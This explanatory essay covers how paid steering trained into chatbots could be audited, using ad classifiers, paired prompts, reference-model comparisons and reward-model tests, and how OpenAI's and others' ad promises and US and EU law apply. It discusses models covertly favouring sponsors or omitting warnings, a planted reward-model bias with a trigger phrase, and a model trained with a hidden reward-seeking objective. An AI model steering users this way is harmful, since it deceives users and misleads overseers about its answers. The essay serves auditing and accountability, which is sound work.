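Newer classifiers are more robust to unfamiliar styles of advertising. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven classifiers on existing examples and tested them on ads in new styles. The hardest to detect were subtle ads that gave rational reasons for a product, written by newer language models. On these, the recall of two older designs (the share of ads they found) fell from over 92 percent to about 60 percent. The best classifier, which labels individual words instead of judging whole sentences, still found 99 percent of them.

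That result is impressive for inserted ads, but each ad was added separately to an otherwise unchanged answer, and the prompts told the models to name the product. Heineking and colleagues expect that classifiers that detect self-contained passages could do worse on designs like MOSAIC, where advertisers influence the whole answer. Labelling individual words may help with such designs, but it can't reveal a missing warning because there is no word to label.

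Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* competition also asked teams to remove ads from answers while keeping the text fluent and relevant. Removal could work well for a sentence about a cold brew bottle at the end of a list of coffee makers. But if a trained preference has led a chatbot to leave out a cheaper loan, deleting the sponsor's name would not restore the missing option.

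### Paired questions

A tester without access to the platform's models can ask the same question twice with one detail changed. The experiments with skincare products and Italian shopping questions in the fourth section changed brand names in this way. A similar test could describe two identical loans, swap the lenders' names and check whether the model still recommends the same lender. The tester could also check whether the answers mention one lender's fees more often than the other's, so the test can detect some framing and omissions. But it measures a preference for a name, which the model might have had without any payment.

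Wu and Bao propose another way for users to block ads. A program would ask the same question under several user profiles or locations, so that different ads appear, and keep only what the answers have in common. This could work for ads that the platform chooses separately for each user. But if a preference for a sponsor is stored in the model's parameters, that sponsor may appear under every profile, and the program would keep it as part of the neutral answer. Wu and Bao also propose having a second model rewrite the answer without promotion. This requires a model free of ads and could fail where paid advice looks like ordinary advice.

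An outsider could also save a chatbot's answers before a lender's campaign and compare them with later ones. If the share of answers recommending the lender rose from 50 to 55 percent, that would be a reason to investigate. But companies often change several things in one update, so the rise could have another cause, such as more text about the lender in the new model's training data.

### Comparing with the reference model

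Access to the reference model solves most of this problem. The tester asks both models the same questions and counts how often each does things that matter to the user, such as listing a particular loan first, mentioning a cheaper one, or including the fees. Qiu and Mei recommend this comparison for framing, but they report no audit of a commercial chatbot.

Omissions can be easy to find this way. In the second section's guitar example, the warning appeared in 20 percent of one model's answers and 0.2 percent of the other's, so about 40 answers from each model would normally be enough to find the difference. But the tester has to think of counting the warnings, because someone who counted only brand names could find nothing wrong.

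If the auditor can also read the probabilities that the models assign to answers, the relation behind DPO allows a more direct test by converting those probabilities into an implied reward for each answer. In the loan example at τ = 1, the sponsor's loan gets log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 and the other loan gets log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61. The difference of 2.2 is exactly the lender's reward advantage. An auditor could calculate the implied reward for thousands of varied answers, sort them by it, and look for features shared by the answers at the top or at the bottom. This might reveal a pattern such as missing warnings even if nobody had thought to count them. Real training only approximates the formula, so the results would be estimates of the reward.

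All of this depends on the right reference model. If the platform added the sponsor's reward and new safety training at the same time, the comparison could not separate their effects. The reference model must also be free of the sponsor's influence. If earlier sponsored answers had already biased it toward the lender, both models might recommend the loan 90 percent of the time, and the audit would find no difference. Qiu and Mei add that a usable baseline must stay reliable despite random variation and small changes in the prompt, and they list this as an open problem.

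Even a perfect comparison of chatbot answers would miss how the answers affect what users later do or want. Finding those effects requires data on users.

### Inspecting the reward, the data and the parameters

An auditor inside the company can test the reward model directly by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the brand, or only in whether they include a warning, and checking which one scores higher. Hahm and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs to find their reward model's bias toward the word "AI". About 25 pairs would usually have been enough to detect a preference as strong as 77 percent. Testing the reward model takes much less work than looking for small changes in a chatbot's answers, and it can reveal a problem before the company trains the chatbot.

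Passing the test does not prove that the system is safe. Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models from other sources, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Picking the best answer with these reward models still made the word more common, because the model's better answers happened to contain it. An auditor therefore has to check whether the model's better answers mention the brand more often.

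Hahm and colleagues proposed a test for hidden bias. It generates 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they fall into two distinct groups, one with higher rewards than the other. Among 200 prompts, the test flagged 50 for the tampered model and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the one the researchers had used to trigger the bias, which is promising. But when they used the test to identify the affected prompts, its false positive rate was 56 percent, so it is not yet a practical detector.

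Developers could use training records to trace where a preference came from. Wu and Bao suggest marking sponsored text with a special tag when it enters the model's input. If the tag stayed attached to users' ratings of the answer in the feedback data, developers could later find those ratings and train a comparison model without them. Records of who gave each rating would also help them trace an outside campaign. These records would only be useful if they were complete, and a company deliberately hiding its influence would have a reason to omit entries.

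Researchers have also practised looking for hidden aims in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

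This was one model with a planted aim, and the teams knew to look for something. A slight preference for one lender could be harder to notice among everything else a commercial model has learned. But an auditor looking for paid steering can start with a list of the platform's advertisers, which narrows the search considerably. The result also suggests that access to the training data and parameters matters a great deal. If a platform deletes the reference model and the feedback records when a campaign ends, later investigators may have little more to work with than the fourth team had.

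## What companies promise and what the law requires

Without such records, the public mostly has to rely on what companies say about their own advertising. When OpenAI started selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026, it promised that they would not affect the answers.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced on January 16 that ads would appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI's central promise, which it called "answer independence," was that ads do not influence answers and that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9. By October 21, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

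According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads appear below answers, and the company is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The more expensive plans have no ads, and OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

In October 2026 OpenAI described how the system chooses an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the main steps:

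1. The system converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for matching ads.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and filters apply the advertisers' targeting and budgets.
4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
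5. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

The models and code that do this are separate from the system that writes the answer. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, describes the auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. This is similar to the search auction in the first section and quite unlike MOSAIC or LLM-Auction, which sell influence over the answer itself. The conversation affects which ad appears, but the promise is that ads do not affect the answer.

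*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an independent large-scale analysis published by the Brookings Institution, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Such research can show whether some groups get more ads than others. Researchers would need the no-payment baseline to learn whether payment also changed the answers above the ads.

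### What other companies do

Google extended ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Google tells advertisers that these ads are labeled and can appear above, below or inside the summary. An ad inside the summary is closer to the answer than ChatGPT's ads, but it is still a separate unit. Google also shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, and Microsoft shows them in Copilot. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that both companies draw these ads from advertisers' existing campaigns, and that the AI search company Perplexity has given up advertising.

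Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people discuss with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It excludes topics such as health, religion and politics. The practice does not change the assistant's answers, but it makes a conversation about things to buy more valuable to Meta than one about poetry. Meta has already trained a chatbot partly on users' "Love" reactions, as the fifth section described, but there is no evidence that it has trained one on advertising revenue.

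Elon Musk came closer to describing paid steering in August 2025, when he told advertisers that xAI would let them pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. He said the ideal time to advertise a specific solution would be when a user is trying to solve a problem. He did not make clear whether the paid solution would be a labelled ad or part of Grok's own advice, and he did not mention training.

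Anthropic decided against advertising. In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), it promises that users of its chatbot Claude will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence the answers, and that answers will contain no third-party product placements that users did not ask for. One of its reasons, which bears directly on training, is that researchers are still learning how models turn the goals they are given into specific behaviour, so a system based on advertising could have unpredictable results.

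Anthropic's pledge leaves the company room to change course, and promises only that it will be open about its reasons if it does. The pledge excludes third-party placements but does not mention Anthropic's own products. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less revenue by forgoing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would. Anyone can check that Claude shows no ads, but outsiders can inspect Claude's training no better than ChatGPT's.

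### What answer independence covers

OpenAI's promises about individual answers are quite specific. Its help page says that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses, that ChatGPT does not receive an ad unless the user chooses to share it, and that clicking on an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user. If true, these statements rule out sponsored text in the prompt and an auction among candidate answers.

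The promise should also rule out deliberately training a model on an advertiser reward. Advertising would then influence the model's answers, and the model would no longer be optimized for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI could hardly defend such training by saying that no advertiser had changed the individual answer.

It is less clear whether the promise covers influence that no advertiser bought. OpenAI's pages on advertising do not discuss training data or reward signals. Wu and Bao worried about ratings of answers that contain sponsored text, a problem ChatGPT mostly avoids by placing ads outside the answer. But a user might rate an answer highly because a convenient ad appeared below it, and a user who shares an ad with ChatGPT brings it into the conversation. OpenAI could clarify this by stating that it removes such ratings and conversations from its training data, or that it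 has tested whether they affect ChatGPT's answers.

A platform's own revenue could also influence the answers without any advertiser's involvement. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. A helpful assistant would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one funded by ads also has a reason to look for a sale. Suppose the reference model mentions a product in 20 percent of its answers about sleep, and the platform adds a reward of 1 for answers that leave room for a relevant ad. At τ = 1, the share rises to 40 percent under the formula from the second section. No advertiser has shaped, ranked or altered the answers, and each ad still appears below the answer with a label. But the broader sentence, that ads do not influence the answers, would be false, so it matters which of the two sentences a regulator holds the company to.

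OpenAI also says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. This commitment is useful, but time is only one measure of engagement. A company could keep it and still reward a model for bringing users back more often or for steering them toward subjects that advertisers pay for. OpenAI adds that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The spirit of that statement would forbid such rewards, but it is a statement of priorities that no one could test.

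Promises about ads do not cover commissions. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that product results were unsponsored and that it did not prefer items with Instant Checkout. But it also said that in ranking merchants that sold the same product, it would consider whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI's stated reason was that this improves the user's experience, and a quick purchase may well do so. It also means that a feature that earns the company money affects the order of results.

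Some paid text may enter answers without the chatbot company's involvement. Many assistants can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured ads that MCP servers place in the results they return to the model. Unlike the ads in most experiments in this field, these are in real use. They resemble Wu and Bao's sponsored text more than a trained preference, because disconnecting the tool removes the ad. A chatbot company could truthfully say that its own ads do not influence answers even if a connected tool's ads do.

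### Promises that change

OpenAI is also developing conversational advertising. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. This is probably acceptable if users remember whose agent it is, since they can then treat it like a salesperson in a shop. But people will read paid answers within ChatGPT, and the promise of independence will cover only some of the conversations there.

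OpenAI has already changed its rules for ads in ChatGPT. In January, it said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its later help page omits "regulated", narrows "health" to "personal health", and says that some advertisers in health and financial services may be eligible. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August. OpenAI has also changed how it orders ads. In February, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the most relevant ad would come first, but the help page now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors.

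None of these changes breaks the promise about answers, which OpenAI has repeated in every announcement, but they show how much the surrounding rules can change within a year. A borrower who asks about loans might now see a lender's ad, which the January wording gave no reason to expect.

### What an outsider can check

| OpenAI's statement | What it would take to check it |
|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and outside the answer | Looking at the screen |
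| Some plans have no ads | Using those plans |
| ChatGPT does not see the ads by default | Partly possible by asking about them, but proof requires the system's logs |
| Ads run on separate systems | Access to the code and the records of what passes between systems |
| Ads do not influence answers | A baseline free of advertising influence |
| Answers are optimized for helpfulness | The reward models and training data |
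| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Training objectives and internal targets |

Keeping the ad system's code separate from the chatbot's prevents the ad system from editing answers, but a model could still learn to favor advertisers during training and keep that preference when it runs on servers with no connection to advertising.

An outsider could compare answers from a free account with answers from a paid one. If sponsors' products appeared more often in the free account's answers, that would be a reason to investigate, though the two plans may run different models, which could also explain the difference. If they run the same model, any preference in its parameters would affect both accounts, and an outsider could not detect it this way.

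OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Even with figures, this would be weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are independent of advertisers, because people can't lose trust over influence they don't notice.

### Is trust worth more than the revenue?

The companies argue for keeping answers independent on commercial as well as ethical grounds. People ask ChatGPT about important and personal matters because they trust it, and a company that sold its answers would risk losing those users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar a year per user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. Ads had not yet reached most countries, so the average understates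 what they could earn, but for now losing one subscriber costs OpenAI as much as it earns from showing ads to many free users.

The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone would find out about the steering. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from each customer, secret steering would add $10, and half of the customers would leave if they learned about it. Over one year, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. The fear of losing trust therefore does the least to discourage steering that is hard to detect. Staff can leak documents, which raises the chance of discovery considerably, and most companies presumably don't make such decisions by arithmetic alone. But the commercial incentive not to steer would be much more reliable if outsiders could audit the answers.

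The pressure to earn more from each ad may also grow. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads, while one known advertiser paid $1.72. One advertiser is weak evidence about the whole market, but if such prices are common, advertisers will eventually want cheaper clicks or more effective ads. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* also suggests that OpenAI has had more ad space than it could sell by itself. Steering would be a tempting way to make ads more effective, since active persuasion worked far better than neutral placement in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

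Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, writes that OpenAI is starting as Google did 25 years ago and Facebook did in 2012, with modest ads at first and a far more aggressive business later. He regards OpenAI's statement that it will add formats, objectives and buying models over time as a gaping hole in its pledges. This is a little unfair, because the same post says that independent answers will "always remain true". But new formats can gradually weaken the separation between ads and answers without formally breaking that promise. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers, which may only mean formats designed for a chat but could also mean native advertising.

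The history of search gives the critics a good case, but a narrower one than they sometimes make. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers, and Google later came to be funded that way itself. In 2013 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told search companies that paid results had become harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Neither case involved secretly selling places in the ordinary results, which Google has always said it does not do. The precedent is therefore strongest on labelling and on companies favouring their own products, the parts of answer independence that OpenAI's wording covers least.

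### US law on deception

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive. Hiding an ad's commercial source can be deceptive, as the fourth section noted, so an undisclosed paid recommendation by a chatbot fits the rule fairly well.

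If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC has a second and possibly easier case against it. In 2020 the comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had described its rankings of loans and other financial products as objective while selling higher positions to the companies it ranked. A chatbot company that promised independent answers and then trained its model to favour a paying lender would be in much the same position, except that the lender would be buying a higher probability of being recommended instead of a higher rank.

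The company might argue that the payment was not material, citing the finding that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change which books people chose. This argument would probably fail if the company had broken a promise, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. It might be stronger if the company had never said anything about its answers.

The law is harder to apply when the influence names no product, as in the fourth section's example of a supplement company that pays to shape answers about fatigue. The FTC's guidance on native advertising mostly concerns ads that readers could recognize if they were labelled, and here there is no separate ad to label. But the general rule covers misleading practices and omissions, and a promise that ads do not influence answers also covers answers without brand names. The Act also forbids practices that cause substantial injury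 people cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. That could cover steering a borrower into an expensive loan, even if nobody made a false promise.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents without first filing a lawsuit, which may be the only practical way to prove that payment caused a chatbot's preference. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they make money from users' engagement. In January 2026, after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about advertising in chatbots to OpenAI and other AI companies, but companies do not have to answer a senator's letter.

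The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's basic ban on deception, and users can't sue under the Act. State consumer protection laws partly make up for these limits, because state attorneys general can enforce them and many also let users sue. A user whose lawsuit gets far enough can demand the company's internal documents. But to get that far, the user needs a plausible reason to suspect that someone paid to steer the chatbot's answers, and a single favorable answer about a loan is not enough.

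### EU law on hidden advertising

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices in all circumstances, whether or not they changed anyone's decision. One is using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for it. Another is answering a consumer's search without clearly disclosing paid ads, or payments made specifically to rank a product higher. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology produces it. Recommending one lender in 90 percent of a chatbot's answers instead of 50 percent, because the lender paid, seems to fit this definition well. Payment can be indirect, for example through a higher commission, so the rule could also apply to a shopping feature that rewards merchants for better terms.

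Both bans apply only when a product is promoted or ranked, so they fit the fatigue answer poorly. The directive's general rules go further and forbid a trader to hide the commercial purpose of a practice if doing so is likely to make people buy something they would not otherwise have bought. Paid framing could qualify, but an authority would have to show a connection between the answer and sales of the supplement, including sales to people who never saw its name.

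Under the directive, courts and authorities can also require a trader to provide evidence for factual claims in its marketing, and can treat a claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. "Ads do not influence answers" is a factual claim, so a national authority could ask a company to support it instead of having to disprove it from outside. This may be the most useful rule in any of these laws for dealing with a trained preference, although nobody appears to have used it that way. National authorities enforce the directive, and consumer organizations can also bring cases.

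The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, requires online platforms to identify each ad in real time, name the advertiser and whoever paid for the ad, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. These rules work for an ad card below an answer but work badly for a preference trained into the model, because the Act defines an ad as information that a platform presents in return for payment for promoting that information. If a chatbot would have recommended a product in half of all answers anyway, it is hard to say that a given recommendation was presented in return for payment. If the chatbot has learned to leave out a warning about the product, it presents no information that could be labeled as an ad. The rules may also not apply to private chatbot answers, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public.

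*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, shows that rules built around formal ads can miss much commercial content. Its counts add up to 1,346 ads: 543 formal ads, 52 other ads with a disclosure, and 751 (56 percent) with no disclosure. Undisclosed advertising may be harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than on TikTok, where viewers can at least see a person holding up the product.

The Act is stricter for services that the European Commission designates as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature. Designated services must keep a public archive of their ads, assess the risks their systems create, and pay for independent audits. The Commission can also demand data and explanations of their algorithms. An archive would list only labelled ads, but auditors could use it to identify advertisers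 whose influence is worth testing. The audits and the Commission's demands could cover training records.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not mention products or ads, so it could cover how a chatbot frames an answer, what it leaves out, or how it gradually changes what a user wants.

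The Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Secretly steering a runner towards good shoes does not meet the harm condition, but steering a borrower towards a loan that costs $5,000 more might. The Act's introductory text says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation, so a company that breaches the consumer rules above could lose one of its defences.

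A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It seems to fit the fifth section's example of a model that pushes the sponsor's loan only on borrowers who urgently need money. Significant harm is also easier to show in that case, but those borrowers' conversations are hard to find.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans, and anyone can complain to them. To prove a breach, an authority would have to show the technique, its effect on decisions and the resulting harm. The directive's list of banned practices requires much less proof. A preference learned by accident, such as from old ratings, might not count as a "purposefully" manipulative technique, even if it cost borrowers as much as a deliberate one.

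| Law | Influence that names no product | Who could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Possibly, especially if the company promised independence | The FTC, with documents it can compel |
| State consumer laws (US) | Depends on the state | Attorneys general and often users, through the courts |
| Unfair practices directive, list of banned practices | Mostly no | National authorities and consumer organizations |
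| Unfair practices directive, general rules | Yes, if it probably affects purchases | The same, and the company may have to support its claims |
| Digital Services Act, ad labels | Hardly | The European Commission and national regulators |
| AI Act | Yes, if significant harm is likely | National market surveillance authorities |

No court or regulator is publicly known to have applied any of these laws to a model trained on advertisers' preferences, so the table is an interpretation of the rules. Some of the gaps would be easy to close. For example, none of these laws expressly requires a chatbot company to keep a copy of the model from before a sponsor's training, or the feedback data and rewards used in that training. Requiring companies to keep them for a few years would cost little compared with training the model, and would let investigators compare the model before and after the sponsor's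 training.
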